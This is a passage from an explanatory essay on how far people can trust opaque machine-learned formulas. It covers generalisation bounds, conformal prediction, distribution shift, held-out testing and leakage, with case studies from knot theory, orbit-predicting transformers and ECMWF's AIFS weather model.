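AI-Descartes used data on methane sticking to mica and on isobutane sticking to silicalite, a porous mineral. The 2021 version lists seven candidate equations for each, and both times the one the prover derived fitted the data worst. For isobutane, that equation was p/(0.709p + 0.157), which was off by as much as 51%. Another candidate, (p + 3)/(0.584p + 4.01), was never off by more than about 10%.

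Neither equation is a good guide. The first is sometimes wrong by half, and the second gives a value of about 0.75 at zero pressure, which would mean that gas sticks to the surface even with no gas present. Silicalite may have two kinds of site, in which case Langmuir's simplest axioms don't describe it. Two of the other candidates had the form that a two-site theory predicts and were off by at most 10% and 14%, but the prover ran out of time before it could derive them.

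The proofs in this test also covered only the form of the equation. The researchers replaced 0.709 and 0.157 with unknown constants to make a derivation possible, and the prover showed that suitable constants exist. These two values came from the data, so no theorem supports them.

Several later systems handle the axioms differently. In *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert*, Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2024) use the data and axioms together to search for a law, instead of fitting equations first and testing them afterwards. The axioms and the law must all be written as polynomials. The method returns a law and the multipliers that combine the axioms to produce it. For example, if the axioms are a − b = 0 and b − c = 0, multiplying each by 1 and adding them gives a − c = 0, and anyone can check the sum. The researchers say these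 derivations depend on the background theory being correct. If the axioms contradict each other, the system can look for the subset that best explains the data.

When a theory's axioms can't explain a formula, AI-Noether finds a smallest set of axioms to add so that the formula follows. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and Cory-Wright, 2025) reports that the system could explain Kepler's third law even when key axioms were missing. *SynPAT* (2025) points out that the system doesn't use data, so its new axioms are hypotheses. Any formula can be derived if it is itself added as an axiom, so filling a gap is weak evidence for an axiom until somebody tests its other consequences. AI-Newton, which *ERBench* (2026) compares with these systems, starts without a background theory and builds one from particular findings.

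### A theorem about error on new cases

People rarely have axioms from which they could derive a large network's output. But some theorems about prediction apply even to formulas that nobody can derive. A generalisation bound, for example, puts an upper limit on a learned formula's error on new cases, given assumptions about how the data arise.

The simplest one is for a formula that fits its training data perfectly. Suppose someone fixes a language for writing formulas before seeing any data, and that a machine then finds a formula b bits long which makes no mistakes on n training cases. Each case is an independent draw from the same source as the cases to come. The argument goes as follows:

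1. Call a formula bad if its error rate on new cases is more than ε. The chance that a particular bad formula gets one random case right is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it gets all n right is less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. There are at most 2^b formulas of b bits. The chance that at least one bad formula gets every case right is at most the sum of their separate chances, and so at most 2^b × e^(−εn). (Adams's rule depends on the same fact about sums.)
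3. Choose ε so that this equals a small number δ. Taking logarithms gives ε = (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, the formula's error rate on new cases is therefore at most

(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

If b is 40, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the bound is (27.7 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 0.3%. This is a strong guarantee, given that a machine picked the formula from about a trillion candidates.

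A network with a million 32-bit constants takes 32 million bits to write out. With 10,000 training cases, the bound on its error rate is about 220,000%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Lowering the bound below 100% would take more than 22 million training cases, and lowering it to 1% would take about 2.2 billion.

The bound depends on the length of the formula, not on whether anyone understands it. A meaningless-looking string of 40 bits gets the same guarantee as a law of physics of the same length. Understanding can help indirectly, because the theorem works for any language fixed in advance, so a physicist can choose one in which the equations she finds plausible are short. If she is right about which equations are plausible, the machine will find a short one that fits, and the guarantee will be strong. The guarantee will still be true if she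 is wrong, but it will be weak.

Most learned formulas make some mistakes on their training data. A similar theorem then limits the error on new cases to the training error plus

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With the same numbers as before, this adds about 3.9 percentage points.

### Bounds for large models

Networks often do well on new cases even when these bounds are vacuous. One way to get useful bounds is to show that a network has a much shorter description than the list of its constants.

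In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy applied a related idea to networks with far more constants than training examples. They looked for networks whose constants could vary randomly without causing many more errors, since such constants don't need many digits. Their networks sorted handwritten digits into two groups with an error rate of about 3%. The theorem guaranteed error rates of no more than about 16 to 22%, which was loose but no longer vacuous.

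Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended such bounds to language models in 2024. They trained a version of GPT-2 in which all the constants depended on a random starting point and a much smaller set of adjustable numbers, so that they could store the result in few bits. They could guarantee that the model would choose the wrong next token at most about 96% of the time. Guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary would be wrong more than 99.99% of the time, so the theorem proves that the model learned something that carries over to new text.

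The same group then obtained non-vacuous bounds for much larger models, including LLaMA 2 with 70 billion constants, by counting tokens rather than whole documents as pieces of evidence. This helps because the training text for such a model can exceed a trillion tokens, while 70 billion constants take 140 billion bits at two bits each. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the researchers needed a different theorem. It limits the average error on new tokens that might have followed the passages in the training text, not on new documents. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues derived bounds of this kind that become tighter as models grow, provided the training text grows in proportion.

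These theorems hold for models that nobody understands, and they help explain why big networks don't simply memorise. They are much less useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, because they limit only the average error in predicting the next token of text like the training text. A model can predict such text well and still give false answers or unsafe advice. A held-out test usually gives a much tighter limit, because the formula is fixed before the test data is used and the b ln 2 term disappears.

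### Intervals that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, puts a range around each of a formula's outputs and guarantees that the range has a chosen probability of containing the right answer. It does not limit the formula's error.

Suppose a hospital uses a network to predict how many days patients will stay, and wants ranges that contain the actual stay 90% of the time. The hospital takes 999 past patients whose records weren't used in training and calculates how far off the network's prediction was for each. If the 900th smallest error is 2.5 days, the hospital gives each new patient a range from 2.5 days below the prediction to 2.5 days above it.

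The proof uses only symmetry. If a new patient and the original 999 all come from the same source, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, ordered from smallest to largest (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 900/1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest. When it is among them, it is no larger than the 900th smallest of the original 999 errors, so the range contains the right answer.

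This works for any formula, however opaque or inaccurate, though a bad network gives wide ranges. The 90% is an average over possible sets of 999 patients, but with that many patients, the coverage for a particular set will usually be between about 88% and 92%.

The 90% is also an average over patients. Suppose one patient in ten is a child, and the network is off by more than 2.5 days for every child but for no adult. The ranges are then wrong for every child, yet the hospital still gets the 90% it asked for. A parent who took 90% as the chance that her own child's range was right would be mistaken, because that chance is zero.

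The hospital could calibrate the ranges for children separately, on their own past cases. Calibrating separately restores the guarantee for any group that someone has thought of and has enough data on, but the hospital can't extend it to every individual patient. Vovk and others have proved that, when patients' details vary continuously, a method that promised 90% coverage for every possible kind of patient without further assumptions would have to give uselessly wide ranges. Someone who knows why the network fails has a better chance of choosing the right groups.

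### When new cases are different

Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction both assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The proof of the 0.3% bound uses this assumption in its first step, and the conformal guarantee uses it to claim that the new patient is equally likely to take any place in the order.

It doesn't take much to break the assumption. Suppose a formula has a true error rate of 1% on the kind of case it was trained on, and 5% of new cases are of a kind it has never seen. If it gets all of those wrong, its error rate becomes

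0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%.

This is almost six times as high, although 95% of the cases haven't changed. In the same situation, the coverage of 90% conformal ranges could drop to 85.5%. The calculation assumes the worst case, and a formula may do well on some unfamiliar inputs, but neither the original data nor the proof shows whether it will.

If people know how the mix of cases will change, they can sometimes correct for it by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. The correction requires another assumption about the future, and it doesn't work for a kind of case that was entirely absent from the old ones.

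Adams's rule shows how to include this doubt. A bound with δ = 0.05 has an uncertainty of 5% if its assumptions hold. If there is also a 10% chance that next year's cases will come from a different source, the uncertainty of the claim about next year could be as high as 15%. Collecting more data of the old kind, or choosing a smaller δ, can't reduce this maximum below 10%.

David Hume explained in 1739 why no proof can remove this premise. There is no contradiction in supposing that the future will differ from the past, so logic alone can't rule it out. Past experience can't rule it out either, because any inference from past experience to the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

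The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, give a mathematical version of the problem. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight settings of three switches, and a learner has seen the right answers for six. The other two answers could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both answers in one of these four cases, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in the remaining case. On average it gets half of the unseen answers right, and so does every other learner, including one that always predicts the opposite. The same is true for any number of settings if every possible rule has equal weight.

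This is consistent with the 0.3% bound. If every rule is equally likely, the answers to 10,000 different training cases are like 10,000 coin tosses. There are 2^10,000 possible sequences of answers, and formulas of 40 bits can produce at most 2^40 of them. The chance that any such formula fits is therefore at most 1 in 2^9,960, so the learner would almost certainly never find one. Finding a formula that short that fits is excellent evidence that the cases so far didn't come from a world where every rule is equally likely.

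In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue that some learning methods are better justified than others, though some people conclude the opposite from Wolpert's theorems. That conclusion, they say, treats a learning method as something that turns data alone into predictions, and so must have a built-in bias that nobody can justify in general. But many standard methods also need a model, which is a set of candidate formulas that people choose for the problem. Learning theory can prove that, given enough data from the same source, such a method will do almost as well as the best formula in whichever set people choose, a guarantee that some methods lack.

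This is a good reply to the claim that all methods are equally unjustified, but the justification is conditional. If every formula in the set is poor, the method will find a poor one. People have to use their knowledge of the subject to choose the model, as the physicist did when she chose a language in which plausible equations were short. They also need a reason to think that next year's cases will come from the same source, and someone who knows how the cases arise may have one. The payroll clerk, for instance, can ask whether the firm is about to introduce night shifts.

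## Testing formulas on held-out data

The payroll clerk can also test her formula on new shifts. Scientists tested formulas this way long before machines began fitting them, sometimes without being able to explain the formulas.

### Two unexplained formulas

In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the light that hydrogen gives off. Physicists had measured the wavelengths of four lines in its visible spectrum. In nanometres, Balmer's formula is

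λ = 364.56 × m²/(m² − 4),

where m is 3, 4, 5 or 6. He had no physical theory to explain it.

An older formula gives the distances of the planets from the Sun. Johann Titius published it in 1766, and Johann Bode made it famous. If the Earth's distance is 1, it is

d = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k,

where k is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Mercury fits only if the second term is left out, and nobody knew of a planet at k = 3.

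| | Formula | Measured | Known when the formula was proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, m = 3 | 656.208 | 656.210 | Yes |
| Hydrogen, m = 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 | Yes |
| Hydrogen, m = 7 | 397.0 | 397.0 | Yes, but not to Balmer |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | Yes |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 | Yes |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | No |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | No |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | No |

Both formulas did well on new cases at first. A colleague told Balmer that astronomers had already measured more hydrogen lines, in the violet and ultraviolet, and his formula matched them to within roughly a tenth of a percent. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, close to the distance the Titius–Bode rule gives for k = 6. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet, in the gap at k = 3. But when astronomers found Neptune in 1846, the rule's predicted distance was wrong by 29%. Urbain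 Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had both calculated where to look for Neptune by starting from roughly the distance the rule gave.

The test records gave some reason to trust Balmer's formula more than Titius's. Balmer had chosen a simple form and adjusted one constant, and his formula fitted four precise measurements to within about one part in 40,000. Titius had used three numbers (0.4, 0.3 and 2), an exception for Mercury and an empty place in the sequence to fit the distances of six planets, and still missed two of them by 4 or 5%.

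The new cases also tested Balmer's formula more severely than the planetary rule. The distances in the planetary rule roughly double at each step, so a planet placed at random would have about a 15% chance of being within 5% of one of them, and two such planets would have about a 2% chance of both matching. Balmer's formula matched several new hydrogen lines. A single line placed at random between the fourth line and the shortest wavelength the formula allows would have had about a 2% chance of coming within a tenth of a percent of the predicted fifth line.

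Even so, neither record could rule out a large error on the next case. Uranus and Ceres weren't a random sample of planets, and nothing in their distances showed that Neptune would follow the same pattern. Balmer's formula could also have failed at m = 20.

Niels Bohr explained Balmer's formula in 1913. In his model, the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, which are proportional to −1/m². When it drops from level m to level 2, it loses energy proportional to 1/4 − 1/m². The wavelength of the light is inversely proportional to this energy, and

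1/(1/4 − 1/m²) = 4m²/(m² − 4),

which is Balmer's expression apart from the constant. Bohr also calculated the constant from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, and came within about 6% of the measured value. Nobody has found an accepted explanation for the planetary rule, and many astronomers think it is a coincidence.

### The arithmetic of a held-out test

A held-out test avoids one weakness of these records because testers can draw the cases at random. If a formula has an error rate of p on cases from some source, the chance that it gets all n independent cases from that source right is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this is about e^(−3), or 5%. So if a formula makes no mistakes on n cases, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 cases, that is 0.03%.

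If the formula makes some mistakes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range for its true error rate. The chance that the error rate on the test differs from the true rate by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²).

Setting this equal to 5% gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)). With 10,000 cases, t is 0.0136, so a formula that gets 8% of the test cases wrong has a true error rate of 8%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points. This range allows for the worst case, and more exact methods give a narrower one when mistakes are rare. For example, 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases imply an error rate of 1%, plus or minus about 0.2 percentage points.

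Unlike the bounds computed from training data, neither calculation depends on the length of the formula. Balmer's equation and a network with a billion constants would get the same guarantee from the same test score, which makes testing especially suitable for opaque formulas.

Testing is less useful when even very rare mistakes matter. Showing that an error rate is below one in a million requires about three million test cases without a mistake. The imaginary network that classified Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs needed an error rate of no more than about one in 36,000, which would take about 108,000 tests without a mistake to show.

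The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 10,000 scans, but these come from only 100 patients and the network is either right about all of a patient's scans or wrong about all of them. Then the hospital has only 100 independent cases, and a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 3%.

### Leakage

A test score can be much too high if information about the answers gets into the formula's input data. Researchers call this leakage. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan surveyed reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields and counted 294 affected papers.

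In 2020 Gregory Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that machine-learning models could distinguish between many types of cancer using traces of microbes in patients' tissue and blood. The models did very well on held-out samples, but in 2023 Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues re-examined the data and found a mistake in how Poore's team had prepared it.

The researchers had adjusted the microbe counts to remove differences between laboratories. But the adjustment also gave different types of cancer different values, even for microbes that hadn't appeared in the samples. For example, a zero might become 3.1 for one cancer and 2.7 for another. A model could then use these values to recognise the cancer. The held-out samples had gone through the same adjustment, so the model got them right too.

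The researchers defended their conclusions, but *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. More held-out samples prepared in the same way wouldn't have exposed the mistake. The critics were suspicious partly because the models relied on microbes that made no biological sense, such as a virus known from shrimp. People who don't understand a formula can still calculate its test score, but they may have trouble noticing that the test is faulty.

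### Using a test set again and again

The calculations above also assume that nobody used the test results to choose the formula. Suppose instead that a team tests 1,000 formulas on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best. If the team fixed all 1,000 before testing, picking the best does little harm. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality must now hold for all 1,000 formulas at once, which widens the range from 1.4 points to about 2.3.

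The problem is much worse if the team uses earlier scores to build later formulas. Suppose 1,000 formulas answer 1,000 yes-or-no test questions at random. About half of the formulas will score slightly below 50% by luck. The team reverses all the answers of those formulas, so that every formula now beats chance on this test, by about 1.3 points on average. It then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 formulas on each question. The small advantages add up, and the vote gets about 79% of the test questions right, but it would get only 50% right on new questions.

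Developers don't usually do this deliberately, but choosing among versions by their scores has a similar effect. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its language models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

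Repeated testing does not always do this much damage. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a set of images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the classifiers' ranking stayed mostly the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder photographs rather than to developers fitting their models to the old test.

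### A pattern in knots

In mathematics, researchers can sometimes test a formula on millions of cases and then try to prove it. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, did both for a claim about knots.

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Its signature is an even integer that can be calculated from a drawing of the knot. Most knots have a hyperbolic geometry, which means the space around the knot has a natural curved shape with its own volume and lengths. Nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature.

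The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from measurements of the geometry. On held-out knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%, and never off by more than 2. This was good evidence that the signature and the geometry were connected, but the network had three layers of 300 units and didn't show how.

They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input. Three numbers stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot. Cut open and laid flat, this surface is a parallelogram. One side, the longitude λ, runs along the knot, and the other, the meridian μ, goes around it. A second network trained on these three numbers did about as well as the first. The mathematicians combined them into a quantity they called the natural slope,

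slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re means the real part of a complex number. The slope is 0 if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and moves away from 0 as it leans over. A straight line fitted to the slope alone also predicted the signature 78% of the time, so they no longer needed the network.

The slope is roughly twice the signature. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the example of a knot with 12 crossings whose signature is −8 and whose slope is about −18.6. Twice the signature is −16, so the difference is 2.6. The researchers first conjectured that this difference could never be much larger than the knot's volume allowed:

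|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

for some constants c₁ and c₂ that work for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported this. One contained about 1.7 million knots, including all those with up to 16 crossings, and another contained about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings.

The conjecture was false. The mathematicians found the exceptions by working out what happens when they twist part of a knot. Suppose they add q full twists to three strands that run side by side in the same direction. For large q, the slope changes by about −9q, but twice the signature changes by only about −8q, so the difference between them grows by about q. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are, so no choice of constants can work. With two strands, both quantities change by about −4q, so the difference doesn't grow in this way.

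The researchers also generated 35,870 knots from braids to challenge the conjecture. These knots were atypical, so even a large random sample might include none like them. As with Pólya's conjecture about prime factors, a random sample could show that exceptions were rare, but not that there were none.

They replaced it with a theorem:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume/(injectivity radius)³.

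The injectivity radius is small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop. Twisting the strands many times creates such a loop, which makes the right-hand side large enough to cover the exceptions. For most of the knots the researchers examined, the radius wasn't especially small, so the bound was still useful.

The proof shows that some constant c works for every hyperbolic knot, but doesn't give its value. From the data, the researchers found that it must be at least 0.23392, and they conjecture that 0.3 is enough. Anyone who uses 0.3 in a calculation is relying on tests, even though the inequality itself is a theorem.

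The mathematicians disproved another of their conjectures by the same method. They had expected that if a knot's signature is large compared with the square root of its volume, the signature has the same sign as the real part of the meridian, which is also the sign of the slope. But if two strands get 17q twists and another three get 8q twists the other way, the slope is about −68q + 72q = 4q, while the signature is about −34q + 32q = −2q. They now conjecture only that the proportion of knots that follow the pattern approaches 100% as the number of crossings increases.

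### Different formulas with the same score

Two formulas can score the same on a test and still disagree on other inputs. Suppose the payroll office compares |x1 − x2| with a second formula, which subtracts the start of the shift from the end and adds 24 if the result is negative. At a firm with no night shifts, both formulas get all 10,000 test cases right, and their error rates are below 0.03% as long as the rota stays the same. If the firm introduces night shifts, only the second formula calculates their length correctly.

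D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test don't determine which of many equally good formulas the machine will produce. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but differed much more on distorted ones, such as photographs made blocky. Networks that detect eye disease in diabetics also differed more when the researchers tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

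Later research found that ordinary test scores are often more informative than this suggests. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers on several kinds of distribution shift, where the cases a formula is used on differ from those it was built and tested on. Classifiers that did better on the ordinary test usually did better on the shifted one too. The exceptions included classifiers that look for tumours in tissue samples from hospitals they weren't trained on. Miller's results are mainly about differences between good and bad classifiers, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared classifiers whose ordinary scores were nearly equal. A higher score can therefore be a good reason to prefer one formula over another, even though formulas with equal scores may not be interchangeable.

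The payroll office could tell its two formulas apart by testing one night shift, because they give different results for every night shift. Testing another 10,000 day shifts would not help. But someone has to think of testing a night shift, just as the mathematicians had to think of twisting three strands.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this kind of hidden difference in a formula for planetary motion. They simulated planets moving around stars according to Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million constants to predict each planet's next position. The training data contained 10 million sequences of positions. On held-out solar systems, the model's R² was above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.)

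Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton's theory explained the ellipses and could be used for other problems, because it gives the force between any two bodies:

F ∝ m1·m2/r²,

where m1 and m2 are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like this. They trained it further to predict forces, using a small number of correct examples, on the assumption that a model that already represented Newton's law should learn this task easily.

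It did badly. For planets in our own solar system, its predicted forces were often clearly wrong. The researchers then trained it on the sizes of the forces in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find short equations that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m1)),

which doesn't depend on distance at all. Neither do two of the others. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

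They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The model had apparently retained little beyond what the original task required. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that "even for something like basic mechanics", there seems to be a long way to go.

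The orbit experiment may have been an unfair test of the transformer in one respect. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so nobody could work it out from the positions alone. This could explain some of the errors in the predicted forces, but not why three of the five laws left out the distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

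Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that the extra training destroyed knowledge the transformer already had. In their version of the experiment, they left the transformer's constants unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of its internal values that matched the true force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the original training range, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the force. After further training like Vafa's, the correlation between the model's predictions and the force was 0.05.

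They also suggest that this happened because the further training data contained only stars of the same mass, so training did little to preserve information the model would need for other stars. The model's internal values became less closely related to the planets' speed and distance, although they still reflected mass.

Further training can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovas poorly. A weighted sum of the internal values estimated the energy of the gas with an average error of 140%, too large to be useful. Further training reduced the error to 18%, but it did this by teaching the network something new rather than revealing what the network had already learned.

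This is a good reason not to treat Vafa's result as a direct measurement of what the transformer had learned. But the evidence that it had learned Newton's law is also limited. The weighted sum was still off by about 25% on average, and the equation the researchers recovered from it contained a 1/r² term plus a term that isn't in Newton's law. They also knew which quantity to look for. A model can contain information about forces without using it to learn a new task, and someone who plans to train the model further needs to know whether it will use that information.

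In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that Vafa's transformer didn't learn Newton's law, but trace the failure to how it was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own list of numbers, which started out random. The model therefore had to learn from the data that neighbouring intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal representation. Without accurate positions, it couldn't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

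Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, which made the models' mistakes less likely to build up. Then they varied how many past positions a model could use.

With 100 positions, the model represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. A weighted sum of its internal values gave the lengths of the ellipse's axes with an R² of about 0.998, but gave the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions the results were reversed: about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step Δt,

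next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A model given 100 positions can predict the next one by fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve, but a model given only two must compute the acceleration, and therefore the force per unit of mass, to predict the third.

The model that fitted ellipses also made more accurate predictions, because using many positions reduced the effect of errors in any one of them. Anyone choosing between the two models by held-out error would therefore pick the one with the poorer representation of force. That would be the right choice for predicting more orbits of the same kind, but Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model based on forces could work in situations very different from its training data, such as a planet whose path isn't an ellipse.

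## The record of opaque formulas in use

Once people start using a formula, they apply it to cases that no tester chose. Learned weather models have built up a good record on such cases. A formula that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis did much worse, and about three years passed before outsiders showed that it could miss most patients with sepsis.

### Forecasts scored every day

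The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems side by side. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network trained on records of the weather since 1979. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and outputs the state six hours from now. It then uses its output as the latest state and repeats the calculation, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

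Anyone can compare Thursday's weather forecast with Thursday's weather. A common score is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. If three temperature forecasts are wrong by 1, 1 and 4 degrees, the score is √(18/3), or about 2.4 degrees. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) calculates such scores continually and publishes them.

AIFS ran four times a day from October 2023, so it had produced roughly 2,000 public forecasts by the time ECMWF (2025) made it operational on 25 February 2025. These forecasts covered every season, but they amount to fewer than 2,000 independent tests because successive forecasts cover much the same weather. A version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time followed in July 2025, and ECMWF upgraded both versions in May 2026.

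ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts are as good as IFS forecasts made up to a day later. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the IFS, but tends to underestimate their strength. The IFS was a strong baseline, since its forecasts had just improved more than in any year for over a decade.

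Scoring forecasts by squared error may explain part of the weakness with cyclones. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second will hit one of two towns, each with a 50% chance, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 if it is wrong, an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 metres per second for both towns always has an error of 20² + 20² = 800. The second forecast scores better, but it predicts a wind that neither town will get. The single-forecast version of AIFS learned by minimising squared error, and Moldovan and colleagues note that models trained this way smooth out the weather at longer range. A set of 51 forecasts can show both possible storms at full strength.

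### Faults that appeared in use

After AIFS became operational, it began to forecast patches of rain far from any real weather system, which ECMWF (2026) calls "rain pox". AIFS takes its starting conditions from the IFS, and an upgrade to the IFS had changed the soil moisture values. Rain makes soil wet, but the network had learned an unphysical connection between the two, so the new soil values led it to forecast spurious rain. Engineers corrected the starting conditions and retrained the network so that errors in soil moisture counted for less. On 27 August 2025, six months after the launch, ECMWF released a version that corrected the rain forecasts.

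The old data couldn't have revealed this fault, because the connection did no obvious harm until the soil values changed. Forecasters noticed it quickly because they could see that it wasn't raining. They also knew enough about weather to tell which way the connection should run, which helped them choose the remedy.

The AIFS team caught the next such problem before it reached users. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that starting the first version of AIFS from a new version of the IFS raised its air temperature errors by up to 20%. The team trained the second version further on trial data from the new IFS, which removed the problem almost everywhere except the Arctic.

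Some faults were simpler to fix. Before the 2025 launch, AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from convection (rising warm air) than rain in total. The engineers passed the total through max(0, x), the same function as in the payroll network. They also made the network output convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1. Anyone can now prove in one line that neither error is possible, without understanding the rest of the network. Training the network with these limits also made its rain forecasts more accurate.

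### Removing the strongest storms

Daily scores barely measure how well a model forecasts very rare weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's average error doubled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, its global average error would rise by only about 0.5%.

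Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what a learned model does with a storm stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, a weather network that is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five sets of training data from 1979 to 2015:

- The full data.
- The data without any moment when the pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data.
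- A set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones and left out other moments at random.
- Two sets without strong cyclones in one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

Five networks were trained on each set, from different random starting points, and tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each network made 51 forecasts for each cyclone, from slightly different starting conditions.

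Hurricane Lee in 2023 was typical. Its winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on strong cyclones everywhere predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the researchers' threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones all predicted that Lee would first weaken and that its pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for the whole five days. A forecaster using them would have expected a moderate storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong. When the researchers started forecasts from storms already stronger than any in the tropical training data, these networks predicted that the storms would weaken towards the values in that data.

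The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. The smaller amount of data can't have been the cause either, because the networks trained on the third set had just as little data and predicted strong cyclones well.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone, but they didn't help. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, so very low pressure usually comes with very strong wind in the tropics, but less reliably elsewhere.

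Networks whose training data left out strong cyclones from only one region did much better. They predicted that every test cyclone in that region would intensify, often to Category 5. For three of the 13 cyclones in the western Pacific, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. So the networks could apply what they had learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to another, even though their inputs implicitly included location.

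Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f × V,

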